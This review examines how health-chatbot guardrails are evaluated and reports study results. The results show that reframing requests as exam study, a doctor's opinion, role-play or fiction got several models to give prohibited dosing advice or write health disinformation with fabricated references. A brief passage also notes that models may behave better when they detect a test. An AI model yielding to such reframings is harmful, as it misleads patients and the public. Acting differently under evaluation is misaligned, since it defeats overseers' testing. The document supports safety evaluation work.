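| Result | 30% would contact a professional with a disclaimer, 6% without | 50% to 89% would seek a second opinion with a disclaimer, 41% to 89% without |

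The most serious problem in the 2026 study is that answers with a disclaimer were more often accurate (six of seven) than answers without one (four of eight). Bad advice alone can make people want a second opinion, so this imbalance could hide a real effect of the disclaimer. For example, 88.7% of participants wanted a second opinion after a chatbot told them that heartburn is never dangerous and then added a disclaimer, but the absurd claim may well have alarmed them more than the disclaimer did.

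The way people could respond also matters. Most participants in the survey already wanted a second opinion without any disclaimer, which left less room for an increase. In the voice experiment, each reply counted as one action, so it couldn't count as both following the advice and contacting a doctor. The survey's figure of 41% agreement is also doubtful, because the paper reports at most 20.9% neutral replies and 15.7% disagreement, which would bring the total to at most 77.6%.

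The voice experiment is smaller and older, but it is better evidence about cause because the researchers controlled when the disclaimer appeared. It shows that a warning can work on people who hear it for the first time. Several participants said they would stop taking it seriously if it came with every answer, and one thought the company was just protecting itself. A spoken sentence is also harder to skip than a line of small print. Neither study observed what people did when they were actually ill.

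### What people did with a chatbot's medical advice

A much larger experiment shows how much is lost between a model and its user. Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 UK adults for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026) and asked each to imagine being the patient in up to two of ten everyday medical scenarios.

Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors had listed the conditions a person should consider. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use anything they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, such as the National Health Service's. Each group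 produced 600 responses.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People who used the same models did far worse:

| Share of cases in which... | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| the model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| the model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
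| the participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people who used the models. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases. Their users did so in fewer than 44.2%, which was not significantly different from the control group, so the models gave people no measurable help in deciding where to go.

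Part of the loss came from what people typed. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read, 16 began with incomplete information. In seven of those, the user added symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked.

The models also made mistakes. Two people gave GPT-4o very similar descriptions of the same type of brain haemorrhage, including a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly.

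The rest of the loss happened after the model had given a useful answer. At least 47% of the participants whose conversation mentioned a relevant condition did not name one at the end. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions participants then listed, 38.7% were relevant, so people were only slightly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions.

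This study tested medical advice rather than guardrails, but a referral is also advice, and it protects people only if they read it, believe it applies to them and choose the right place to go. Participants who used the models didn't rate their situation as significantly more urgent than the control group did, and all the groups tended to underestimate the urgency. Even if models refer most people to a professional, as they did in the 2026 test of patients' questions, the referrals may have little effect on how urgently people act. The comparison is loose, since the two studies used different questions and mostly different models.

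The participants weren't ill, and they earned £2.25 for taking part. People with real symptoms might read more carefully, or they might panic and skim. The experiment ran from August to October 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced the three it tested. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests but say it is unclear whether real users would benefit. Their caution is reasonable, because the old models could already produce most of the answers. A newer model could still help by asking better questions or giving one clear recommendation instead of several possibilities.

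How much harm warnings prevent depends on how often they appear and how often they deter readers. Let *a* be the share of dangerous answers that carry a warning, and *c* the share of readers deterred by the warning, among those who would otherwise have followed the answer. If the two are independent, warnings prevent a fraction *a* × *c* of the harm. If *a* is 90% and *c* is 25%, for example, they prevent 22.5% of it. Adding warnings to the remaining dangerous answers would raise that only to 25%, while doubling the share of readers deterred would raise it to 45%.

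Operators who already attach warnings to most risky answers therefore have more to gain from making those warnings more effective. Denecke and Gabarron recommend warnings that name the specific risk and tell the user what to do, such as calling emergency services for chest pain. Asking a question before giving advice could also help. If GPT-4o had asked both people with headaches whether the pain had come on suddenly, it might have sent both to hospital.

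## How guardrails are tested against ordinary users

Researchers usually test guardrails by sending a chatbot requests that it shouldn't fulfil and counting how often it fulfils them. The resulting compliance rate depends on the chatbot, which requests the researchers chose, how they accessed the model and what they counted as a failure.

### Writing and repeating the requests

A test starts with a list of prohibited behaviours. Buskila took five from Google's documentation for MedGemma, the medical model he tested: naming an exact dose, giving a definite diagnosis, prescribing a treatment, giving a verdict on a drug combination, and saying emergency care can be skipped. Using the developer's own rules makes a failure hard to dispute. But a correct warning against combining two drugs also breaks those rules, so Buskila cautions that his results measure how often the model broke the policy,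 not how often it did harm.

The next step is to write plain requests. Buskila generated 50 questions per behaviour using a program that filled sentence templates with drugs, symptoms and conditions. Other researchers can reproduce them exactly, but patients don't write from templates. The 50 questions about emergencies also cover only 14 different ones. The model should have declined all 250 questions, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Detecting over-refusal requires a separate set of harmless questions.

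Buskila then put every question in six forms, so a difference between forms can't come from one form having harder questions. One form was the plain wording, and the others added repetition, insistence, an attempt to override the model's instructions, an exam setting or a doctor's supposed opinion. But the wordings are fixed in advance, so the test leaves out users who adjust their next attempt after a refusal.

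He sent each version three times, for a total of 250 × 6 × 3 = 4,500 requests. On average, 89.8% of the three answers to a request shared the most common label. A two-to-one split counts as 67% on this measure, so up to about 31% of the requests got answers with different labels. A test that sends each request once can't detect such differences. In *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, Modi, Alex and colleagues (2026) sent 90 requests for health disinformation to each of six chatbots, but only once per request.

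### Testing the product or the bare model

Buskila's test left out filters, so his results reflect the model's learned refusals. Modi and colleagues tested the public chat products on their default settings, so their results also reflect the effects of any filters and hidden instructions the companies had added. A product test is closer to what users experience, but it can't show which guardrail stopped an answer.

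Many researchers test models through a programming interface (API) rather than the chatbot, because the API lets them send thousands of requests automatically. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford team sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini both ways, within seconds of each other. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average, and repeated answers were slightly more consistent. The team tried to close the gap by adding publicly circulated system prompts and varying the model's settings, but neither worked reliably.

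None of the nine benchmarks measured refusals of harmful requests, and the team could match each product only to the closest available API model. So the result doesn't show whether an API test makes guardrails look better or worse than they are.

In *Not the Same Protector*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared the routes for two soft guardrails. They gave models from four companies the same account of an injury after a quarrel and collected 30 replies from each model through each route.

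| Replies out of 30 | Claude | Gemini | GPT | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked about the user's safety: API | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asked about the user's safety: typed chat | 23 | 28 | 4 | 0 |
| Asked about the user's safety: voice chat | 22 | 8 | 15 | 4 |
| Advised medical care: API | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Advised medical care: typed chat | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Advised medical care: voice chat | 25 | 25 | 21 | 10 |

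An API test would have missed the safety questions entirely, but it would have made the medical advice look more dependable than it was in voice chat. The API and the products ran different versions of the models, which may explain part of the gap. The study also used only one scenario, so the difference in how the two guardrails changed matters more than the exact counts.

Most tests also use a new chat for each request. This prevents one answer from influencing the next, but it misses what happens in long conversations. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, using another language model to play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. In the chat product, the two models referred the user to outside help at similar rates overall, but ChatGPT-4o's referrals peaked at the fourth turn and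 then declined, while ChatGPT-5's increased until near the end.

Results here also differed greatly between the product and the API. ChatGPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often in the product, even though OpenAI offered that API version for evaluating the chat model's behaviour. For ChatGPT-5, the gap was smaller, and the product did somewhat worse than the API.

The date of a test also matters. When tested through the API in August 2025, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as many harmful behaviours as protective ones. By October, protective behaviours outnumbered harmful ones by a similar factor, although the model's name in the API had not changed. Newer models have since replaced both versions, but test results for any model that its developer can update without notice can go out of date in the same way.

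### How the coding rule decides the verdict

Someone then has to label each answer. Buskila used three labels: refusal, hedge (a partial answer) and compliance. An answer that contained the prohibited content counted as compliance, even with a disclaimer. Modi and colleagues counted an answer as disinformation only if it presented a false health claim as fact. They counted it as safe if the chatbot refused, corrected the claim or clearly stated that the content was inaccurate.

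Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a social media post claiming that carrots cure short-sightedness, and the chatbot's policy prohibits writing such posts. The two rules would label four possible answers as follows.

| Chatbot's answer | Buskila's rule | Modi's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Declines and says that carrots don't cure short-sightedness | Refusal | Safe |
| Writes the post and adds a note that the claim is false | Compliance | Safe |
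| Writes the post and advises seeing an optician | Compliance | Disinformation |
| Writes the post and adds nothing | Compliance | Disinformation |

If a chatbot answered every such request with a post and a note that the claim was false, its failure rate would be 100% under Buskila's rule and zero under Modi's. Both rules score a full refusal the same way, so they differ only on soft guardrails. The advice to see an optician doesn't change the score under either rule, because it doesn't indicate that the post is wrong.

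Each study's rule arguably suits the other study better. Modi and colleagues were concerned with malicious users, who can delete the note before posting. Buskila was concerned with patients, who read the warning along with the advice. They may heed the warning, although experiments on disclaimers suggest that many wouldn't.

Researchers could avoid the conflict by recording separately whether the answer contained the prohibited content and whether it carried a warning. Readers could then apply whichever rule fits the threat. They can't do this with Modi's published counts, because those combine refusals, corrections and answers that carried disclaimers.

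### What zero failures can show

In Modi's test, ChatGPT and Claude each produced no disinformation in response to 90 prompts. This doesn't mean that their failure rate is zero. As with a user's repeated attempts, the chance of no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the failure rate. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect score, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

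p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a chatbot passes n independent prompts without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 90 prompts, the limit is 3/90, or about 3.3%. The true rate may be much lower, but the test can't rule out 33,000 failures in a million similar requests. To lower the limit to 0.1%, a chatbot would have to pass 3,000 independent prompts without a failure.

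Modi's prompts weren't independent in this sense. They covered only six topics, with an average of 15 prompts on each, and a chatbot that recognises one false claim about vaccines will probably recognise the same claim in other wordings. If ρ is the correlation between results on the same topic and m is the number of prompts per topic, the 90 prompts carry about as much information as

90 / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

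independent ones. With m = 15 and an invented but modest correlation of 0.2, that is about 24 prompts, and the limit rises to about 12%. In the extreme case, where a chatbot passes or fails all the prompts on a topic together, the test has only six independent results and the limit is 39%.

Repeating a prompt doesn't solve this, because three answers to one question give less information about other questions than one answer to each of three questions. Buskila therefore resampled whole questions, with all their repeats, when he estimated the effect of each reframing, instead of treating the 4,500 answers as independent. Resampling still can't account for kinds of question missing from the test.

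### How far judges agree

Two judges can agree often by chance if most answers are harmless. Suppose each of them labels 90% of answers safe without reading them. They will agree on 82% (0.9² + 0.1²). Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where P is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If the judges in this example agreed on 91% of answers, kappa would be (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends this to three or more judges by averaging the agreement over all pairs.

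Buskila had three programs label every answer. The first was a language model with written instructions. The second searched for patterns, such as a number followed by a unit of dose. The third was a model trained to judge whether one text implies another, which he used to check whether the answer implied that the chatbot had given the prohibited content. All three agreed on only 36.1% of answers, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.26.

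This is low enough to make the headline figures unreliable. The compliance rate for the plain questions was 29.0% according to the language model, 12.9% according to the pattern search and 6.0% according to the third judge. Buskila used the language model's verdicts as his main result, which is sensible because a pattern search can't distinguish quoting a dangerous claim from endorsing it. But he reports no human labels to show which judge was most accurate.

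Buskila argues that the reframings rank the same under every judge, even though the rates differ. His figures only partly support this. The exam setting came first or second under all three judges, but the appeal to a doctor's opinion came second under the language model, last under the pattern search and first under the third judge.

Human judges don't always agree either. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, two research assistants rated the strength of eight behaviours at every turn, and their ratings correlated at only 0.41. Both agreed more with GPT-5, which graded the same conversations, than with each other.

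Modi's two reviewers, by contrast, agreed on all 540 answers. Their decision was simpler, and one of them had also entered the prompts, so he presumably knew which chatbot had written each answer. Perfect agreement suggests that a rule is easy to apply, but reviewers can also agree when the rule fails to identify harm.

### HarmScore

A compliance rate treats a vague answer and a detailed set of instructions as equal failures. Chan, Ri and colleagues (2025), in *SPEAK EASY*, propose a finer measure called HarmScore. It rates an answer's actionability *A* (whether it gives clear steps) and its informativeness *I* (whether it gives relevant details), each from 0 to 1. A refusal scores zero. Any other answer scores the geometric mean of the two:

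HarmScore = √(A × I).

An answer with clear steps but almost no useful detail might have *A* = 0.9 and *I* = 0.1. Its HarmScore would be 0.3, while an ordinary average would be 0.5. HarmScore uses the geometric mean because an answer needs both qualities to be much help to someone who wants to do harm.

The team chose informativeness and actionability for HarmScore after an experiment with human raters. GPT-4 rewrote ten harmful answers into 16 versions each, covering every combination of four qualities: actionability, informativeness, coherence and conciseness. Twenty people rated how harmful the 160 versions were. In a statistical model of their ratings, informativeness had a weight of 0.45 and actionability 0.11, while the other two had almost none. These results support dropping coherence and conciseness, but they don't support HarmScore's equal weighting of informativeness and actionability.

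Chan and colleagues then asked 27 graduate students to label 360 answers as harmful or not, with three labels per answer. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.62, much higher than for Buskila's programs. HarmScore correlated with the students' judgments at 0.726, compared with 0.723 for a simple success-or-failure verdict from GPT-4o and 0.638 for a specialised classifier. Overall, HarmScore's extra detail brought almost no improvement over the GPT-4o verdict. On misinformation, HarmScore did worse than both alternatives, with a correlation of 0.424, because a persuasive false article can do harm without giving the reader any steps to follow.

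HarmScore also has weaknesses as a test of medical guardrails. It rates whether information is relevant, not whether it is correct, so sound advice and a dangerous mistake can get the same score. Including a warning doesn't change the score. HarmScore also identifies refusals by matching set phrases, so an answer that begins by declining and then supplies the content could score zero.

### A mental health tool tested in use

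Researchers can also check what a guardrail lets through while people use the product. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) describes such a check in a randomised trial of Woebot, a mental health app. For two weeks, 81 adults used a version that generated some of its replies with a language model, and 79 used a version with scripted rules.

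The generative version had several guardrails. One classifier checked messages for signs that a user intended to harm themselves or others, blocked those messages from reaching the language model and offered the user a list of helplines. Another redirected off-topic messages. The prompt told the model not to diagnose or give medical advice, and further checks screened its output for harmful content, banned words and incorrect formatting.

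Before the trial, testers played 42 invented people, each with a life situation, a mood and a set of negative thoughts, and saw no violations. After the trial, two members of the study team reviewed each of the 2,207 replies that the model had generated for participants. They found none that gave advice or a diagnosis, used offensive language or answered an off-topic question.

The reviewers also noted four undesirable replies that counted as passes because they broke none of these rules. Three were in Spanish, to a user who had written a message in Spanish. In the fourth, the mental health app told a user with a hangover that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories".

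If the 2,207 replies were independent, finding no failures would put the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at 0.14%, by the rule of three. But the replies came from only 81 people. If failures depended mainly on the user, the limit would be closer to 3.7%, and about 7% for the 42 invented people. Randomisation doesn't strengthen the evidence for the pass rate either, because only one of the two groups received generated replies.

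Campellone and colleagues also excluded many of the hardest cases from the trial: people who had attempted suicide in the past year or reported suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent. The classifier flagged messages from at least 17 of the 81 participants. Those messages never reached the model, so the review of generated text doesn't cover how the app handled them. The paper also doesn't report how many worrying messages the classifier missed.

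All the researchers worked for the app's maker. They tested a now outdated model in October 2023, so the trial's pass rate does not show how well current chatbots would do. Reviewing every generated reply is still a good design for a small service, but human reviewers could not check every reply from a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

### Tests on real conversations

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the model broke the harassment policy in 17.8% of deliberately difficult test conversations. On a sample representative of ordinary traffic, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of replies would break it, a rate about 300 times lower. Neither figure accounts for the filters around the model.

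*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) checks the accuracy of OpenAI's forecasts of how a new model will behave in ordinary use. To make a forecast, the team has the new model rewrite the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations and runs automatic graders on the results. After release, the team applied the same graders to the model's real conversations and compared the results with the forecast. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations.

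For types of prohibited content whose rate changed by at least half, this method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the difficult prompts. The models also recognised this kind of test far less often than traditional tests, which matters because a model may behave better when it detects a test.

The forecasts of exact rates were less reliable. For GPT-5.4, they were no more accurate on average than assuming the rates would stay the same as the previous model's. In the worst case, for a type of misbehaviour unrelated to prohibited content, the team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2.

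The sample also excludes users who don't let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models, and all of ChatGPT's temporary chats, which people may prefer for embarrassing or dangerous questions. Because the new model writes only one reply per conversation, the test can't measure how a user would react to its refusal.

OpenAI tests longer exchanges by simulating users who hold extended conversations with the model about mental health and self-harm, and it grades every reply instead of only the last. It reports the share of replies that comply with its policy, but that figure doesn't show how many conversations contain a failure. If 1% of replies fail and each conversation has 20 replies, anywhere from 1% to 20% of conversations could contain a failure, depending on whether the failures are concentrated in a few conversations or spread across many.

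Outside researchers can't normally see a company's private conversations, but Williams and colleagues found that WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, also gave useful, though weaker, forecasts. Independent testers could therefore run a similar check on several companies' models. But if they used an API, their tests might not include the filters that protect users of the chat product.

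## Lay attempts to get prohibited medical advice and health disinformation

Ordinary users can get harmful health content in several ways. They might ask for advice the chatbot isn't supposed to give, such as an exact dose. They might ask it to write something false, such as an article claiming that vaccines cause autism. Or they might ask a question based on a false claim they believe. A refusal can stop the advice or the article, but a person who believes something false needs a correction, so the failure rates for these situations measure different things.

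### Prohibited advice from a medical model

The most detailed results on requests for advice come from Buskila's July 2026 test of MedGemma, which used 250 questions in six everyday forms. According to the main judge, the model gave the prohibited content in 38.0% of its 4,500 answers.

| Compliance rate by form of request | Diagnosis | Exact dose | Treatment | Skipping emergency care | Drug interactions | All subjects |
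|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 33% | 17% | 5% | 2% | 87% | 29.0% |
| Demand for an answer | 48% | 19% | 4% | 0% | 89% | 32.1% |
| Demand to override what the model knows | 52% | 18% | 3% | 0% | 91% | 32.7% |
| Question repeated in one message | 49% | 36% | 12% | 0% | 90% | 37.3% |
| Appeal to a doctor's authority | 59% | 36% | 47% | 25% | 51% | 43.7% |
| Exam study | 84% | 71% | 18% | 1% | 91% | 53.1% |
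| All forms | 54.2% | 33.0% | 14.9% | 4.7% | 83.2% | 38.0% |

Presenting the question as exam study raised compliance by 24 percentage points (95% confidence interval 19 to 29). Of the 250 questions, 69 went from safe to compliant and 2 went from compliant to safe, based on the majority label of the three answers to each question. The appeal to a doctor's authority raised compliance by 15 points (8 to 20).

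The two crude demands raised compliance by only 3 or 4 points, and neither increase was significant when Buskila compared the same questions with and without the demand. He calls these demands "essentially inert", which is a little too strong. They raised compliance on diagnosis from 33% to about 50%, and his regression, which uses every answer instead of the majority of three, found small but significant increases for both. Repeating the question also doubled compliance on doses. Insistence may work where the model's refusals are already inconsistent, but it never got the model to say that someone could skip emergency care.

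The subject of the question mattered more than its form. Drug interactions accounted for 44% of all compliant answers, and many of those answers were medically sound because they warned against a dangerous combination. Excluding drug interactions, the compliance rate was 14.4% for plain questions, 43.5% for exam study and 42.0% for the appeal to a doctor, so the two reframings were about equally effective and each roughly tripled the rate.

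They worked best on different subjects, however. Exam study had its largest effect on diagnoses and doses, perhaps because exams test such facts. The appeal to a doctor had its largest effect on treatment, where it raised compliance by 42 points, and it was the only form that raised compliance on emergency care. Of the 42 answers in the study that said emergency care could be skipped, 38 came after this appeal. In one, the model told a person who described a seizure of more than five minutes to follow their doctor's supposed advice and stay at home. It told users who asked similar questions plainly to call emergency services.

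The appeal to authority attributed a specific piece of unsafe advice to a doctor and asked whether the model agreed, so the study can't separate the effect of the authority from the effect of the suggestion.

The same design may partly explain why this appeal lowered compliance on drug interactions. Buskila suggests that asking for the model's opinion invites it to disagree. But the judge also scored this form differently, counting a reply as compliance only if the model endorsed the unsafe advice or gave it as its own. A reply that contradicted the doctor and called the combination unsafe could pass, although the same verdict would count as a failure after a plain question.

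### Refusals that turned into answers

When a reframing worked, the model usually went straight from refusing to complying. Buskila compares the guardrail to a switch rather than a dial. The model refused 66.1% of the plain questions and hedged on 4.9%. When the questions were framed as exam study, refusals fell to 43.6% and hedges to 3.3%, so compliance rose by at least as much as refusals fell. With the appeal to a doctor, refusals fell by 18 points, while compliance rose by 15 and hedging by between 3 and 4.

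This is bad for patients, because a model that hedged could still explain how a medicine works without giving the dose. OpenAI's safe-completion training aims for that kind of answer. When a question was framed as exam study, MedGemma instead used inconsistent arithmetic to invent a dose of a blood thinner for a six-month-old baby.

But the result depends on how the answers were labelled. Answers with a disclaimer still counted as compliance, so some soft guardrails may have remained after the switch. The judges also disagreed about hedging. The judge that checked what each answer implied labelled 40% to 50% of answers as hedges, which would make the guardrail look much more like a matter of degree.

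The study is a single-author preprint that tested one small, 4-billion-parameter model on English questions built from templates, with no external filters. Its 38.0% figure is therefore not an estimate for ChatGPT or for a finished medical product. It is more informative for companies that download MedGemma and build a service on it, since they have to add filters themselves. Buskila points out that a filter for crude override phrases would catch requests that rarely work but miss the more effective reframings, because they read like ordinary messages.

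### Requests for disinformation on six public chatbots

Modi and colleagues tested finished products between 27 and 30 November 2025 by asking six chatbots for content supporting six false or unsupported claims: that sunscreen causes cancer, that sugar causes cancer, that an alkaline diet cures cancer, that vaccines cause autism, that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19, and that genetically modified foods are used to control the population.

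Each chatbot received 30 direct requests, 30 that gave it a role to play and 30 that presented the content as fiction. The table shows how many of the requests produced disinformation.

| Chatbot (model) | Direct, of 30 | Role-play, of 30 | Fiction, of 30 | Total, of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 19 (63%) | 10 (33%) | 25 (83%) | 54 (60%) |
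| Gemini (Gemini 3.0 Pro) | 0 | 30 (100%) | 28 (93%) | 58 (64%) |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 14 (47%) | 21 (70%) | 25 (83%) | 60 (67%) |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 14 (47%) | 28 (93%) | 24 (80%) | 66 (73%) |

Across the six products, 26% of direct requests produced disinformation, compared with 49% of requests that included a role and 57% of those framed as fiction. Gemini refused every direct request but complied with 58 of the 60 indirect ones, so a test of direct requests alone would have ranked it with ChatGPT and Claude. Modi and colleagues conclude that Gemini's protection depended more on how a request was phrased than on its substance.

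Reframing requests didn't always increase compliance. Grok complied with fewer requests when assigned a role than when asked directly. It may have treated the role as a warning sign, but the study can't show this. With only 30 requests over six topics, one or two claims could also account for the difference.

ChatGPT and Copilot both ran on OpenAI models, but Copilot produced disinformation 60 times and ChatGPT never did. They used different model versions, which could explain some of the gap. Microsoft also controls Copilot's instructions and filters, so a company can't assume that a model will be as safe in its own product as in the developer's.

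The requests were explicitly for false content, so these rates describe what someone with no technical skill could get if they wanted to mislead others. They don't describe what happens when someone asks Gemini whether sunscreen is safe. All the companies have moved to newer models since November 2025, so the table may no longer reflect how their products behave.

### What a refusal of the first request is worth

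Other systems' refusals also depended on the wording, as Gemini's did. In *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave seven models up to four chances to write medical disinformation between 27 February and 12 March 2025. The seven were two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, three OpenAI models in ChatGPT, and two in Copilot.

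The researchers gave each model 50 disinformation tasks. They first asked directly, requesting two supporting references. If the model declined, they presented the request as fiction, and if it declined again, they asked it to play a doctor. Finally, they repeated the role-play request in a new chat, in case the earlier refusals were influencing the model.

Of the 350 tasks, 126 (36%) produced disinformation at the first request and 174 (50%) after a reframing. The models held out in only 50 (14%). The two DeepSeek models were the weakest overall, but the first round alone would have suggested the opposite:

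| Model | Complied with the direct request | Complied by the end | Direct refusals that gave way to fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12 of 50 | 49 of 50 | 37 of 38 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 36 of 36 |
| GPT-4o with reasoning, in Copilot | 19 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 15 of 31 |

After the fiction request, the Copilot model still refused 16 tasks. It complied with none of them in the third round and one in the fourth. This fits the MedGemma results, where the right context worked better than pressure.

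Yang and colleagues' study doesn't fully prove that reframing overcame the refusals, because they never repeated the direct request, and a few refused requests might have succeeded on a second plain attempt. Buskila's design sends every form of a question several times, so it is better for measuring the effect of reframing itself.

The 50 tasks also covered only 14 claims, one for each medical specialty, and several weren't clearly false. Writing that coffee is bad for the heart is less harmful than writing that smoking is healthy. The overall rates probably overstate how often the models wrote something that doctors would agree was dangerous.

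The references are more worrying. Of the 600 the models supplied, 336 (56%) pointed to publications that don't exist, and another 51 were real publications that didn't support the claim. The request included an explicit instruction to check that the references were authentic. A journal title under a false claim gives readers more reason to believe the claim, and few people look references up.

These results are especially relevant to hospitals, because more than 820 in China had adopted DeepSeek by May 2025. However, the researchers used DeepSeek's public chat service, and a hospital's own installation might have different guardrails or none. The models they tested are also well over a year old.

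### How updates changed the ranking

The test by Modi and colleagues grew out of an earlier one that Menz, Kuderer and colleagues (2024) reported in *Current safeguards, risk mitigation, and transparency measures of large language models*. The earlier results are out of date, but they show how quickly protection can change. In September 2023, the researchers sent each of five chatbots 40 direct requests for articles claiming that sunscreen causes skin cancer or that an alkaline diet cures cancer.

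ChatGPT wrote all 40 articles. Google's Bard wrote 37 in 23 minutes, and Meta's Llama 2, which the team used through HuggingChat, wrote 36. Claude 2 and Copilot wrote none, even after the team made 80 further attempts with each, using fiction and role-play.

The study's design also helped show where the guardrails were. Claude 2 refused both on Anthropic's own site and on Poe, a service that offers models from several companies, while Llama 2 complied on Poe, so the protection seemed to be built into Claude rather than Poe. Copilot and ChatGPT both used GPT-4, but only Copilot refused, so Microsoft had probably added its own safeguard.

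Twelve weeks later, in December 2023, that safeguard was gone, and Copilot wrote disinformation on five topics without any reframing. Menz and colleagues couldn't tell whether Microsoft had removed the safeguard on purpose or broken it by accident.

Modi and colleagues describe Copilot as having declined between 2023 and 2025, from refusing every direct request to complying with almost half. That is true if the comparison starts in September 2023. But the decline had already happened by December of that year, and there is no sign in these figures that Copilot got worse after that. The studies together suggest a less orderly history:

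| Date of test | ChatGPT | Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Wrote all 40 articles requested directly | Wrote none, with or without reframing |
| December 2023 | Wrote disinformation directly on one of five topics, and on the others after reframing | Wrote it directly on all five |
| February–March 2025 | Weaker than Copilot | Stronger than ChatGPT, but its best model still complied with 70% of tasks |
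| November 2025 | Wrote none in 90 attempts | Wrote it in 60 of 90 attempts |

The rows come from different sets of requests, and Yang and colleagues used business versions of both products, so the numbers can't be read as a trend. Even so, the two chatbots' ranking reversed more than once in about two years. A hospital that chose Copilot for its safeguards in September 2023 would have lost them by late December.

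ChatGPT's improvement is probably real, but a change in the coding rule makes it look larger. In 2023, 37 of its 40 articles carried a note that the content was fictional or that readers should check it with a doctor, and the researchers still counted them as disinformation. In 2025, they counted an answer as safe if it clearly stated that its content was inaccurate. Some of the 2023 articles might have counted as safe under the later rule.

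Comparing only direct requests also makes the improvement in Google's chatbot look larger than it does when role-play and fiction requests are included. Bard wrote 37 of the 40 articles in 2023, and its successor, Gemini, turned down all 30 direct requests in 2025.

Menz and colleagues reported the failures to the companies behind the three chatbots that had complied from the start, and none confirmed receipt. The team also found no public record of which reported problems the companies had fixed. Outsiders can therefore learn about a lost safeguard only by rerunning the tests, which *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review from October 2026, recommends.

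### Images and videos

Images can also spread disinformation. *Evaluation of Generative Artificial Intelligence Safeguards Against the Creation of Images* (Chu, Modi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten image generators in May 2025 with direct requests on five themes. The requests were for pictures that promoted sunbeds as safe, insulted overweight people, showed drinking during pregnancy as safe, made vaping look healthy, or made teenagers who smoke look cool. Each generator received 10 differently worded requests per theme, and each request was made twice.

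Two reviewers judged whether the resulting images conflicted with public health guidance, and agreed on 97% of the results. Of the 1,000 requests, 521 produced a harmful image. The number per tool ranged from 0 of 100 requests for ChatGPT to 98 for Reve. Adobe Firefly produced 9, Meta AI 21 and Stability AI's Dream Studio 89.

The tools in the middle show how uneven a single product can be:

| Harmful images out of 20 requests | Sunbeds | Weight | Alcohol in pregnancy | Vaping | Teenage smoking |
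|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recraft | 19 | 11 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Flux | 17 | 20 | 6 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini | 13 | 17 | 1 | 18 | 15 |
| Midjourney | 5 | 12 | 8 | 20 | 20 |
| Ideogram | 17 | 1 | 15 | 17 | 20 |

Recraft never produced the pictures of teenagers smoking, while Ideogram always did. Gemini blocked nearly all the requests about alcohol in pregnancy but hardly any about vaping. These patterns seem to result from separate decisions about particular subjects, not from a general ability to recognise pictures that could harm people's health. The MedGemma results were similar, with a strong guardrail on emergency care and almost none on drug interactions.

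Products from the same company differed too. OpenAI's ChatGPT made no harmful images, but the company's video generator, Sora, made harmful videos for 26 of 50 requests in June 2025. Sora complied with all 10 requests about teenage smoking but only 1 of 10 about alcohol in pregnancy. Google's video tool, Flow, complied with 15 of 50 requests.

A strict guardrail could also block harmless pictures, so Chu and colleagues sent each tool 100 requests with the harmful part removed. Eight of the ten tools, including ChatGPT, produced every image. Flux produced 97 and Recraft 84. This test was easy, because the remaining request could be as simple as a picture of a person. A health teacher's request for a poster warning teenagers about cigarettes would be a harder and more useful test.

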